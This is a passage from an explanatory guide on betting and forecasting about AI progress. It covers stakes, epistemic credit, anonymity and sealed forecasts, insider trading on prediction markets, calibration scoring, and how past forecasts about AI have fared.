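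Play money may be useful even to forecasters who can't spend anything. Todasco (2025), in *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, had three language models predict whether six others would answer 100 mathematics and logic questions correctly. In one version the models only said yes or no, and in the other they also bet between 1 and 100,000 imaginary coins on each prediction, at even odds. They were right 81.5% of the time with coins and 79.1% without, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = .089). The size of the bets was more informative, since predictions with 1,000 coins or fewer on them were right 74% of the time and 168 of the 170 largest bets were right. But the models without coins had no way to express confidence, so the experiment can't show whether betting works better than asking for a probability.

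### Choosing the stake

The right stake depends on what the bettors want from the result.

| Purpose | Suitable stake |
|---|---|
| Compare two forecasters over many questions | Points, with every probability on record |
| Make both people check their facts before one bet | Enough money to be annoying to lose |
| Insure against an outcome | Money, in proportion to what the bettor would need |
| Show strangers that a belief is sincere | A large sum or donation, at odds that are not obviously bad |
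| Bet on human extinction | A prepayment with the interest stated separately, if the optimist trusts the pessimist |
| Bet on a question that resolves in ten years or more | A small sum that each side keeps until the end, or a settlement based on a public forecast |

Ana and Ben can keep the $100 and $300 in their contract. They both expect to be alive at the end of 2027, the wait is short, and losing wouldn't ruin either of them. If they want to know which of them forecasts AI better, they could add twenty smaller questions for points, which would take some evenings but no money.

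## Staking reputation, and betting anonymously

If Ana and Ben bet on twenty questions for points with no monetary value, they risk only some of the trust that other people put in their next forecast. Reputation of this kind is the only stake in many public arguments about AI, and people who bet money in public usually risk some reputation too.

### Epistemic credit as arithmetic

An onlooker can keep track of this trust by giving each forecaster a weight. After each outcome, the onlooker multiplies each forecaster's weight by the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Only the ratio between the weights matters, and epistemic credit is what one forecaster gains in that ratio. For Yudkowsky's 16% and Christiano's 8% in the olympiad bet, the two possible changes were

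gold: 0.16 ÷ 0.08 = 2, in Yudkowsky's favour

no gold: 0.92 ÷ 0.84 = 1.095, in Christiano's favour

These factors correspond to the one bit and the eighth of a bit that Christiano calculated. By this rule, an onlooker who had trusted Yudkowsky and Christiano equally should have trusted Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano after the gold medals of 2025. Without the medals, Christiano would have had 52% of the total weight.

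Christiano remarked in the comments on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* that these weights behave as if the two men were betting their credit by the Kelly rule. For example, if each starts with 1,000 points and they bet at a price of 12%, the midpoint, Yudkowsky should stake (0.16 − 0.12) ÷ 0.88 = 4.5% of his points, or 45, and Christiano should stake (0.92 − 0.88) ÷ 0.12 = 33% of his, or 333. Those stakes are in the right ratio for a price of 12%, so they can bet these amounts against each other. After a gold medal, Yudkowsky holds 1,333 points and Christiano 667, a ratio of 2 to 1. Otherwise, Christiano holds 1,045 and Yudkowsky 955, a ratio of 1.095 to 1.

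The same arithmetic works for a series of questions. Here is how it might go for Ana and Ben if we add two invented events to the one in their contract.

| Event | Ana | Ben | Did it happen? | Ana's weight relative to Ben's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any results | – | – | – | 1.0 |
| Top ECI score of 190 or more | 50% | 16% | No | 0.6 |
| Second event | 70% | 40% | Yes | 1.0 |
| Third event | 20% | 30% | No | 1.2 |

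Ana loses the only question with money on it and still ends up slightly ahead. But if she had given 0% to something that then happened, her weight would be zero, and no later success could restore it.

Forecasters also have to set the credit they want in advance, through the probabilities they publish. Yudkowsky's 16% forecast would have doubled his weight relative to Christiano's if an AI won gold. Christiano guessed that Yudkowsky would then want more credit than that, so he suggested publishing a higher probability beforehand, but Yudkowsky stayed at 16%. At 32%, a gold medal would have quadrupled Yudkowsky's relative weight, while no gold would have raised Christiano's by 35% instead of 9.5%.

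### How far an onlooker should move

Christiano originally wrote that the winner should get these multiples of the loser's weight. After a reader proposed 1.05 for a gold medal and 1.005 otherwise, he moved the passage to a footnote. He still thought his numbers were right for someone actually combining two experts' forecasts by weight, but onlookers also have other evidence about both men, which may overlap with the evidence from the bet.

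The reader's 1.05 is less arbitrary than it looks. Suppose there is a chance w that the two olympiad forecasts really followed from the men's broader views of AI. Otherwise both views imply the same 12%, and the men's figures differ by accident. A gold medal then favours Yudkowsky's view by

(0.12 + 0.04w) ÷ (0.12 − 0.04w)

which equals 1.05 when w is about 7%. That is a low figure, but there is a good argument for something like it. Christiano's own estimate had more than doubled while he was preparing the bet. In proportion, the gap between the two men was therefore no larger than the change that a little homework had made to one man's forecast. An onlooker who only wants to know who is better at guessing the results of AI in mathematics contests can reasonably move further.

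The reader would also have given Yudkowsky more credit for a gold medal in 2022 than for one in 2025. The arithmetic can't reflect this difference when each person has given a single probability covering all four years, but it could if they had given one for each year.

### What audiences remember

Few audiences do this arithmetic. People remember that Yudkowsky was right about the olympiad and Christiano was wrong, but forget that both thought a gold medal unlikely. They also forget thresholds. In July 2024 Google DeepMind's systems reached the silver-medal standard, which a casual onlooker might have counted in Yudkowsky's favor. Christiano had said in advance that a silver wouldn't count that way, since he himself had put about 20% on a bronze or silver.

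Forecasters often reinterpret the result when they lose. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected predictions from 284 political and economic experts over about two decades for his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). When a prediction failed, experts tended to say that it had almost come true, that it would come true later, or that something unforeseeable had intervened. Any of these can be correct, so they are hard to argue with. Tetlock also found that the experts journalists consulted most were, on average, less accurate than the obscure ones.

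An audience that remembers only successes rewards bold forecasts whether or not they are accurate. Suppose a commentator gives a 90% probability to each of ten independent events that actually have a 10% chance. At least one of them will happen with 65% probability, and the commentator can cite it for years. If exactly one happens, epistemic credit would divide the commentator's weight by 9⁸, or about 43 million, relative to someone who had said 10% every time. Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, found a milder version of this in the *Wall Street Journal*'s forecasting surveys, where economists who had correctly called the most extreme outcomes tended to have worse records overall.

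Christiano thought there was a good chance that he and Yudkowsky would both lose standing by betting publicly. One reason was that someone who bets after little preparation knows their position probably has silly flaws they haven't noticed. Another was that it is easier to taunt someone over a mistake than to gloat about a win. He also mentioned adverse selection, presumably meaning that the people keenest to accept a public offer are those who have spotted what is wrong with it.

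The second of these hazards can prevent bets. Ana gives a score of 186 a 69% chance, so she should refuse an even bet for reputation if a loss would hurt her more than 2.2 times as much as a win would help (0.69 ÷ 0.31). The same goes for Ben on the other side. If a loss would hurt each of them three times as much as a win would help, neither will bet, and onlookers may conclude that the two don't really disagree. Another reader in the same discussion thought losing needn't be humiliating if both bettors are good sports. This is probably true between friends, but bettors can't control how strangers behave.

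### What a public name does to a forecast

Research on how people's forecasts change when their names are public comes from economics and psychology. The people studied were forecasting economic growth, political events and other people's behaviour, so the findings apply to bets about AI only by analogy.

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting*, modelled a forecaster who wants to look well informed. Suppose everyone can see that the trend points to an ECI score of 186, while Ana has private evidence that points to 194. She trusts the two equally, so her honest forecast is 190. Readers who believe she is honest can work back from 190 to 194, and they will later judge her evidence by how close 194 came to the actual score. But Ana expects the score to be 190, so she would look better informed if readers thought her evidence had pointed there. She therefore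 forecasts 188, halfway between 186 and 190.

Readers eventually allow for this, and then they can't take any exact figure from her at face value. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's equilibrium, forecasts are no longer biased towards the trend, but they become vaguer. Ana can credibly tell her readers that she expects a score above the trend, but not that she expects exactly 190.

The second model is a contest in which only the most accurate forecaster gets a prize, and it pushes people away from the consensus. A forecaster near the consensus has many rivals who would be right at the same time, so forecasters have an incentive to exaggerate whatever makes their forecasts different. A public name can therefore make people either too cautious or too bold, depending on whether their audience rewards sound judgement or predicting what others missed. Public argument about AI seems closer to the contest,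 at least for people who make a living from attention.

Studies of professional economists give some support to both models. Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999) studied twenty years of growth forecasts from the Blue Chip survey, which prints the names of the firms. The average forecast was more accurate than nearly every individual forecaster, yet many forecasters regularly departed far from it, especially those at the kinds of firm that gain most from publicity. Lamont (2002) studied *Business Week*'s annual survey, which also named its forecasters, and found that their forecasts became more extreme and less accurate as they grew older and better established.

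Stark (1997) did not find Lamont's pattern in a Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia survey that publishes individual forecasts without names, as one would expect if concern for reputation caused the pattern. But economists were not randomly assigned to the two surveys, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Many forecasters also seem to send anonymous surveys the same figures they give their clients, in which case anonymity would change little.

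Tetlock's experiments on accountability come closer to isolating the cause. Tetlock and Kim (1987) asked people to predict how strangers had answered a personality questionnaire. Those who learned beforehand that they would have to justify their impressions made more accurate predictions, with more appropriate confidence. Those who learned it only after reading the evidence did no better than people who didn't have to justify theirs. In a review of such studies, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) concluded that accountability improves thinking mainly when people expect it from the start and don't know what their audience believes. People tend to adopt their audience's opinion if they know it, and to defend what they said if they have already committed themselves.

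In a larger test, Chang, Tetlock and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to different kinds of accountability in a ten-month tournament. Forecasters who were held accountable predicted more accurately than those who weren't. Those accountable for their accuracy did better than those accountable for their reasoning, though forecasters accountable for their reasoning shared knowledge better.

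This is fairly good evidence that having to answer to someone helps. A large public audience may not help, because most people who bet on AI know what their readers think. A LessWrong user who expects slow progress and a critic of AI who privately expects fast progress could both feel pressure to give the forecast their readers favor. Ana and Ben would probably do better to explain their forecasts to Clara, their judge, before they bet, provided she keeps her own opinion to herself.

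### Betting without a name

Someone at an AI company may not want their manager to know that they expect its next model to disappoint. An academic may give human extinction a probability that their department would find embarrassing. Both can forecast more honestly if nobody knows who they are. Well-known people also have more to lose from a public mistake. Tetlock promised his 284 experts anonymity, and without it he would probably have had a smaller and less distinguished sample. Anonymous bettors can't use their bets to impress people.

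Betting anonymously reduces the reputational stake, because people can't publicly shame a bettor they can't identify. An opponent also can't see whether the bettor works for the company in question or owns its shares. And an anonymous bettor can abandon a bad record. Three yes-or-no questions have eight possible sets of answers, so a person with eight accounts can cover all of them, be certain that one account gets everything right, and then delete the other seven. Covering ten questions takes 1,024 accounts, which a computer program can still manage easily.

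A lasting pseudonym fixes much of this if its owner lists every bet under it, including the losses. Several people in the bets described earlier have used one. Scott Alexander and Vitor accepted the pseudonymous writer Gwern as the judge of their bet, because years of published work can build trust in a pseudonym, and its owner then has a reputation to lose. Onlookers should give more weight to an old account with a mixed record than to a new one with a perfect record.

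A third party who knows the bettors' names can deal with conflicts of interest and duplicate accounts. Ana could bet publicly as "Forecaster 12" while Clara confirms that Forecaster 12 is one person, has no other account in the contest, and doesn't work for an AI company. Clara could also disclose a conflict without naming Ana, for example by announcing that Forecaster 12 owns shares in Nvidia. Ana's anonymity then depends on Clara's discretion, and in a small field a few such details may identify someone.

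For money bets, the third party can also hold both stakes until the bet is settled. This escrow matters more for anonymous bettors than for friends, because an anonymous bettor who doesn't pay is hard to sue or embarrass.

### Sealed forecasts

A forecaster who wants to keep the forecast itself secret for a while can publish a cryptographic hash of it. A hash function turns any text into a short string of fixed length. Anyone can compute the string from the text, but nobody can feasibly recover the text from the string or find a second text that produces the same string.

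1. She writes "Top general ECI score at the end of 2027 will be 190 or more: 50%", and adds a long random string.
2. She runs the whole text through a standard function such as SHA-256 and posts the 64-character result somewhere that records the date.
3. After the deadline, she publishes the text and the random string. Anyone can run them through the same function and check that the result matches.

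The random string is necessary because there are so few likely forecasts. Without it, Ben could guess her wording, hash the sentence with every whole percentage from 0 to 100, and see which of the 101 results matched.

Two people can also use hashes to reveal their figures at the same time. In Besiroglu's method for settling a long bet in stages, Ana and Ben would not need Clara if each first posted a hash of their figure and revealed the figure only once both hashes were public.

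A seal proves what Ana wrote and when, but not that she wrote only one forecast. She could seal a yes and a no on the same day and open only the one that turned out right. To rule this out, she has to number her sealed forecasts in public and promise to open all of them by a set date. Onlookers should then count any that stay closed as the worst forecast she could have made. This works only if all the seals belong to one name or one lasting pseudonym.

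### Inside knowledge

An AI company's employees have the best reasons to bet anonymously, and they are also the most able to abuse anonymity. In December 2025, a handful of accounts on Polymarket, a real-money site where traders use pseudonyms, bet that OpenAI would release a new language model by the 13th. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on the 11th. Four of the accounts together made over $13,000, according to The Information's *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions*.

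A few months later it emerged that OpenAI had fired an employee over such bets. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*, citing *Wired*, reports that an internal investigation found the person had used confidential OpenAI information in connection with prediction markets. OpenAI has not published the person's name or trades. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* quotes more of the *Wired* report, including an analysis by the data platform Unusual Whales, which flagged 77 positions in 60 accounts as suspected insider trades on OpenAI events since March 2023. Many were bets on the release dates of products such as Sora and GPT-5. Unusual Whales judged accounts partly by their age, trading history and size of investment. Some lucky outsiders will also fit that description, so the 77 positions are only suspicions. The true number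 of insider trades could be much lower or higher.

These cases are mostly about when a company will release something. Employees have a huge advantage there, because their colleagues choose the date. Their advantage would be smaller in predicting the top ECI score at the end of next year, which also depends on other companies. But someone who had seen an unreleased model's results would still know far more than Ana or Ben.

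In early 2026, Semafor asked more than 100 companies, banks, law firms and other businesses about their policies, and few had explicit rules on prediction markets (*Companies largely quiet over insider trading on prediction markets*, 2026). OpenAI was an exception, having updated its policy shortly before it dismissed the employee. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Prediction Markets and Your Compliance Program* (2026), argues that an employee who uses confidential information to bet breaches a duty to the employer, even if the information falls outside the definitions in securities law.

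American prosecutors have begun to bring criminal cases, though the two best known aren't about AI models. In May 2026 they charged Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer, who allegedly used an internal tool to look up the year's most popular searches and made $1.2 million betting on them. According to CBS News' *Google employee accused of making over $1.2M on Polymarket through insider trading*, Google said that all its employees could use the tool, but that betting on what it showed was a serious breach of policy. Spagnuolo asked the court in September to dismiss the charges, and the headline of Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026) summarises his defence.

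His case also shows how little a pseudonym may hide. He allegedly traded as "AlphaRaccoon" and changed the name after journalists asked about the account's success. Broadband Breakfast's *Google Employee Accused of Insider Trading on Polymarket* (2026) explains that investigators still followed the cryptocurrency to an account opened in his name with an Italian identity card.

The other defendant is Gannon Ken Van Dyke, a soldier who allegedly bet on the American operation to capture Nicolás Maduro, then the president of Venezuela. He has pleaded not guilty. According to Știrile ProTV's *Polymarket a alertat justiţia în cazul soldatului de elită*, Polymarket reported him, and prosecutors say he placed 13 bets worth about $30,000 in all and made $409,881. His lawyers argued in early December that he couldn't have known his bets were illegal because nobody had faced such charges before, but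 the judge answered that there is always a first time.

In October the same court had refused to dismiss the case. Legal 500's *Court Allows First Prediction Market Insider Trading Prosecution To Proceed* (2026) lists five counts against Van Dyke. Two apply only to government information. A third is misappropriation, which means trading on information in breach of a duty to whoever supplied it, and the court held that American commodities law covers this. An AI researcher who bet on an employer's unreleased benchmark scores might face the same charge. However, the court left for trial whether these bets count as "swaps", the type of contract on which the charge depends, and other courts could disagree with a pretrial ruling.

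Regulators are also reducing anonymity on exchanges. Tupikova (2026) reports in *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule* that a Commodity Futures Trading Commission rule will require exchanges to collect data on traders' identities from 29 January 2027. An exchange will then keep names that other traders can't see, roughly as Clara does for Forecaster 12.

Some economists, notably Robin Hanson, have argued that insiders improve prediction markets because their trades move prices towards the truth. This is a reasonable argument about markets, which exist partly to produce accurate prices, but onlookers use a bet between two people to compare their judgement. If Ana saw an unreleased model's score and raised her probability of a 190 to 95%, her weight relative to Ben's would be multiplied by about six if the question resolved yes. Onlookers would mistake her access for good judgement.

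An employee can also leak information without betting any money. If a researcher at a leading company publicly goes from 40% to 95% on a capability question overnight, attentive readers will guess that the researcher has inside information. Sealing the forecast delays the leak until the researcher opens it. But a seal can't show what the researcher knew when writing the forecast, so onlookers still need a separate statement about whether it relied on inside information. In most friendly bets, one sentence is enough. For example, the reader who claimed that most people in deep learning would go higher than Yudkowsky's 16% later added that this claim didn't rest on inside evidence about theorem-proving projects.

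Ana and Ben could put the same thing in their contract as a ninth line. Each would declare their employer, any shares in AI companies and any unpublished results they have seen. Anyone who can't do so without breaking a confidence doesn't bet. If one of them learns something confidential after signing, the other isn't harmed as long as the terms stay fixed, so whoever learns it should not propose larger stakes or an early settlement. Even using the right to concede early, which is otherwise harmless, could reveal confidential information. If Ben joined an AI company in the summer of 2027 and paid Ana her $300 in September, she would have a good idea of what his employer was about to release.

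## Learning calibration from settled bets

Settling one bet won't tell Ana and Ben whether the events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. To find out, they need many settled forecasts and the probability they gave for each. A list of wins isn't enough, because winning 14 bets out of 20 would mean Ana was well calibrated if she gave herself a 70% chance in each, overconfident if she said 90%, and too cautious if she said 50%.

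Public forecasters often don't give probabilities. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its own predictions as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Few forecasters publish their misses so openly, but without probabilities nobody can tell whether 33 hits is good. Most of the predictions were about unusual events, so anyone who predicted that nothing unusual would happen would also have scored well, as the publishers admit. The success rate also depends on how partial hits are counted. For the predictions made in 2025, it is 20% if they count for nothing and 45% if each counts as half.

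### Splitting the Brier score

Suppose Ana has 50 settled forecasts. She puts those with the same probability together and counts how many of the events happened.

| Ana said | Forecasts | Events that happened | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| 30% | 10 | 4 | 40% |
| 50% | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| 70% | 10 | 6 | 60% |
| 90% | 10 | 8 | 80% |

Her average Brier score is 0.218, and she can split it into three parts:

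Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + difficulty

- Calibration error is the average squared gap between what she said and the frequency in that group. Her gaps are ten points in four groups and zero in the other, so the average is 0.008.
- Discrimination is the average squared gap between each group's frequency and the overall frequency, which is 50%. It measures how well she separates likely events from unlikely ones, and comes to 0.040.
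- Difficulty is the overall frequency times one minus itself, or 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.250.

Together these give Ana a score of 0.008 − 0.040 + 0.250 = 0.218. If Ben had said 50% to every question, he would have been perfectly calibrated but would have scored 0.250, because his forecasts would have had no discrimination. Ana's lower score makes her the better forecaster, even though she is less well calibrated.

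Difficulty depends only on the questions. If only 10% of the events had happened, someone who said 10% every time would have scored 0.09 without distinguishing any event from another. So Ana can't compare her 0.218 with the score of someone who answered different questions. She also has to check the scale, because many psychologists add the squared errors for both the event and its opposite, which doubles the score. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) gives a 75% forecast of something that happens a score of 0.125, while the scale used here gives it 0.0625.

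### How many forecasts it takes

Ana's table seems to show overconfidence, since her 90% events happened only 80% of the time. But a perfectly calibrated forecaster would also have gaps, because ten events rarely split in exactly the right proportion. For a group of n independent forecasts at probability p, luck alone produces an average squared gap of

p(1 − p) ÷ n

Averaged over Ana's five groups, this is 0.017, about twice her actual calibration error, so the size of her gaps is no evidence that she is miscalibrated.

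If a perfectly calibrated person makes 20 independent forecasts at 70%, they should expect 14 of the events to happen, but the number will fall outside the range of 10 to 18 (50% to 90%) only about one time in forty. Narrowing that range to within ten percentage points of 70% takes about 84 forecasts, and to within five points about 336. These figures apply only if the questions are independent, which questions about AI rarely are.

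Ana can get more out of a small record by combining groups. A 10% forecast that something will happen is also a 90% forecast that it won't, so she can count how often the side she favoured was right. Excluding her 50% forecasts, she favoured a side 40 times with an average confidence of 80%, so she would expect to be right 32 times. She was right 28 times. A calibrated forecaster would do that badly about one time in twelve, so mild suspicion is reasonable. Combining groups can hide errors that offset each other, such as overconfidence at 90% and underconfidence at 60%.

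### Ninety-nine wins out of a hundred

A bettor can win almost every bet and still be a bad forecaster. *How to Construct Bets* gives the example of someone who wins 99 bets in 100 by betting against events that have a 1% chance of happening, but who puts their chance at 0.1%.

Suppose the odds imply a probability of 0.5%, so the bettor risks $99.50 each time to win 50 cents. By their own estimate, they expect to gain 40 cents per bet. After 100 bets, they have typically won 99 times, for $49.50, and lost once, for $99.50, so overall they have lost $50 to an opponent who won only one bet.

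It is fairer to compare the number of wins with the number the odds imply. At these odds a bettor must win 99.5 times in 100 to break even, so 99 wins is slightly too few. Someone who bets on long shots at 4:1 and wins 30 times in 100 has beaten the expected 20. *How to Construct Bets* recommends betting mainly when one person's probability is above 50% and the other's is below, partly because both then have a reasonable chance of winning each bet.

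The Brier score does little to expose this mistake either, because forecasting 0.1% instead of 1% worsens it by less than 0.0001 per question on average. Epistemic credit is more sensitive, because the single failure cuts the bettor's relative weight by a factor of ten. But each question still provides only about 0.02 bits of evidence on average, so it would take roughly 160 questions to reach odds of 10:1 in favor of the 1% forecast.

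### The questions that become bets

A betting record is a biased sample of a person's forecasts, even if they wrote down every probability. Ana and Ben bet only where they disagree, and they disagree more often on questions that one of them has misjudged.

Suppose Ana and Ben are equally accurate, and each is well calibrated over all their forecasts. They make 20 separate bets, and in each one Ana gives her side a 69% chance of winning while Ben gives it 31%. An onlooker who sees both figures should put the chance at about 50%, so Ana will probably win around ten. Each will have given their own side 69% and won about half the time, so both will seem badly overconfident, though neither is over all their forecasts. If Ben's errors are typically twice as large as Ana's, the onlooker should give her side about 61%, so she will still look eight points overconfident.

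The sample also depends on whether opponents agree to bet. When Ana offers a bet and Ben refuses because he thinks she is right, her forecast never enters her betting record. Ana can deal with these sampling problems by recording her probability for every question she considers, including those where nobody would bet against her.

Collections of public predictions have a similar bias. In *2025 in AI predictions*, Taylor graded twelve predictions about that year, and most overestimated AI progress. One gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics. The only one Taylor graded as simply correct was Gary Marcus's prediction that no system would solve more than four of his and Brundage's tasks by the end of the year. Taylor notes that people who make striking predictions about the near future are more likely to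 expect impressive AI. The collection is therefore better evidence of which predictions attract attention than of what most informed people thought.

### Training, feedback and stakes

The best evidence that people can learn to forecast better comes from the Good Judgment Project, a university team in a forecasting tournament that an American intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two years, which included 199 questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. The researchers randomly assigned some people to take a 45-minute course in probability, which taught them to start from how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. They also randomly assigned people to work alone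 or in online teams that shared news and criticised each other's reasoning.

The table gives average Brier scores, halved to match the scale used here, for forecasts made in the middle two weeks of a question's life.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.200 | 0.195 |
| Alone, probability training | 0.180 | 0.180 |
| Team, no training | 0.165 | 0.160 |
| Team, probability training | 0.150 | 0.140 |
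| Superforecasters | – | 0.095 |

Training cut the error of people working alone by about 10% in the first year and 8% in the second. Working in a team cut it by about 18% in both years. The researchers put the top 2% of forecasters from the first year, the superforecasters, into elite teams, so their strong results mix the effect of selecting good forecasters with the effect of teamwork.

*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that less than an hour of training improved Brier scores by 6–11% in experiments over four years. People who practised more were also more accurate, but they chose how much to practise, so their diligence may explain part of the difference.

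A forecaster's score can improve without better calibration. In Ana's invented record, removing all calibration error would improve her score by less than 4%, so a 10% gain would have to come mostly from discrimination. Mellers and colleagues report that training and teamwork improved both calibration and discrimination. Timing affected scores more than training did. The scores of untrained people working alone improved from 0.22 in the first week of a question to about 0.155 in the last, mainly because they knew more by then. Comparing two forecasters is unfair unless they made their forecasts at about the same time.

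Older laboratory studies tested feedback more directly. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave people 11 sessions of 200 probability judgements each, with a detailed calibration report after every session. Their calibration improved considerably, but almost all of the gain came after the first report. It carried over only modestly to some other tasks and not at all to the rest. Benson and Önkal (1992) found that forecasters' calibration improved when they were shown how well calibrated they were, but changed little when they were told only what had happened. This suggests that Ana will learn little from winning and losing bets unless she also makes the table.

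The Good Judgment experiments can't show whether stakes help, because forecasters received $150 for the first year and $250 for the second regardless of their accuracy. They improved anyway, though leaderboards did display the best scores. Play-money markets have also done about as well as real-money ones, so a bettor who wants better calibration should probably spend an hour on training before raising the stakes.

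### How forecasts about AI have fared

At the end of 2024, the website AI Digest began asking people to forecast AI progress in 2025. Epoch AI analysed the 421 responses. Most respondents with AI experience had five years or less, and half of all respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. About a third also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer, so their calibration can be tested directly.

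| | Level when forecast | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result | 80% ranges that held the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
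| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

Across all seven questions, about 77% of the ranges contained the result, close to the 80% respondents intended. However, everyone was forecasting the same seven results, so if one more model had done unexpectedly well, hundreds of people would have looked overconfident at once. Epoch also raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% after publishing its analysis, so the percentage for that question may be based on the older figure.

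The revenue forecasts had the largest error. Revenue grew almost fivefold, while many respondents expected it to triple at most. The starting figure was also out of date, but tripling even the correct figure of $6.4 billion gives only $19 billion.

SWE-bench Verified was the one benchmark on which the median forecast was clearly too high. Epoch doubted that faulty problems had held scores down, because other analyses had found faults in only 5–10% of them. OpenAI's later audit found serious faults in at least 82 of the 500 problems, so a model that solved all the others honestly would have scored at most about 84%, below the median forecast of 88%. Part of the error was therefore about the test and not about AI, much like the mistakes Barnett blamed himself for when he conceded.

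The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings for its models. The median respondent gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and OpenAI raised all three. These median forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion, before anyone could settle that question.

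#### One forecaster's predictions for 2026

Ajeya Cotra, who took part in the search for a bet between Christiano and Yudkowsky, came third in the AI Digest survey, but she overestimated nearly every benchmark and underestimated revenue, predicting about $17 billion. In January 2026 she published new forecasts on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, with a median of 169 for the top ECI score at the end of the year. The frontier was already at 167 in September, and another three and a half months at 14 points a year would bring it to about 171, so her median was probably a little low. She also expected METR's longest 50% time horizon to reach 24 hours, but by early March she thought this was too conservative.

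Cotra also named five tasks she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of 2026, and five harder ones she put at about 20%. She scored them in August (Planned Obsolescence, 2026).

| Field | Easier task (80%) | August | Harder task (20%) | August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
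| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a film of festival standard | Not done |
| Making games | Make a simple two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour game | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest 2026 olympiad problem | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Ambiguous |

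Cotra concluded that AI was reaching the milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted, though this was an overall impression rather than a calculation. Two AI models did much of the scoring, and their scores differed on the party and, at first, on the film. In August a task could already count as done but not yet as failed, so a mid-year score tends to make progress look faster. She also noted that she chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which makes them easier for AI too.

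The final results will be weak evidence about her calibration. If each of the five easier tasks really has an 80% chance and they are independent, AI will manage exactly four of them 41% of the time, all five 33%, and three or fewer 26%.

#### Grading a scenario

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025, a detailed story in which AI automates its own development during 2027. The story has no probabilities, so the project grades it by how fast real events are moving compared with the story. A pace of 65% means that the world took 100 days to cover what the story covered in 65. In early 2026, the project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* put the pace at roughly 65%. The story predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of 2025, but the best real score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the story, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18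 billion.

The result depends on how one averages the predictions. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, so the graders averaged within each category first. A plain average over the predictions gives 75%, and the median is 84%. A chart published with the story also contained an error. The time horizon grew at 66% of the pace shown in the chart, but at 104% of the pace predicted by the model behind it.

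In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to 70–90%. It had also changed its method and dropped the oldest predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, where progress had been slow. This probably explains some of the increase. The largest miss was public concern about AI, which had hardly changed in the survey the group uses. In the story, China's government was also merging the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but the group had seen no sign of this.

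*Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) independently grades another well-known forecast, a 2024 essay that expected AGI by 2027. It rates three of the essay's eight main predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, and four as open or too early to judge. It also lists the evidence that would reverse each verdict, which makes it harder to adjust the standard later.

#### Experts and superforecasters

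Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute collected forecasts from 169 people, some of them superforecasters and some experts in the relevant subjects, according to its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probabilities forecasters had assigned to the outcomes that occurred on four AI questions.

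| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, and the superforecasters were further off. They gave the olympiad result a 2.3% chance, well below even Christiano's 8%. All four results depended on the same burst of progress in language models. If they had been independent, the experts' weight relative to the superforecasters' would have grown about 65-fold.

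Over all 38 questions, the experts and the superforecasters were about equally accurate. The experts expected more change in both AI and climate, which helped their accuracy on AI but hurt it on climate, where they expected too much from green technology. For the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, their median forecast was $3.50 a kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the price was $7.50.

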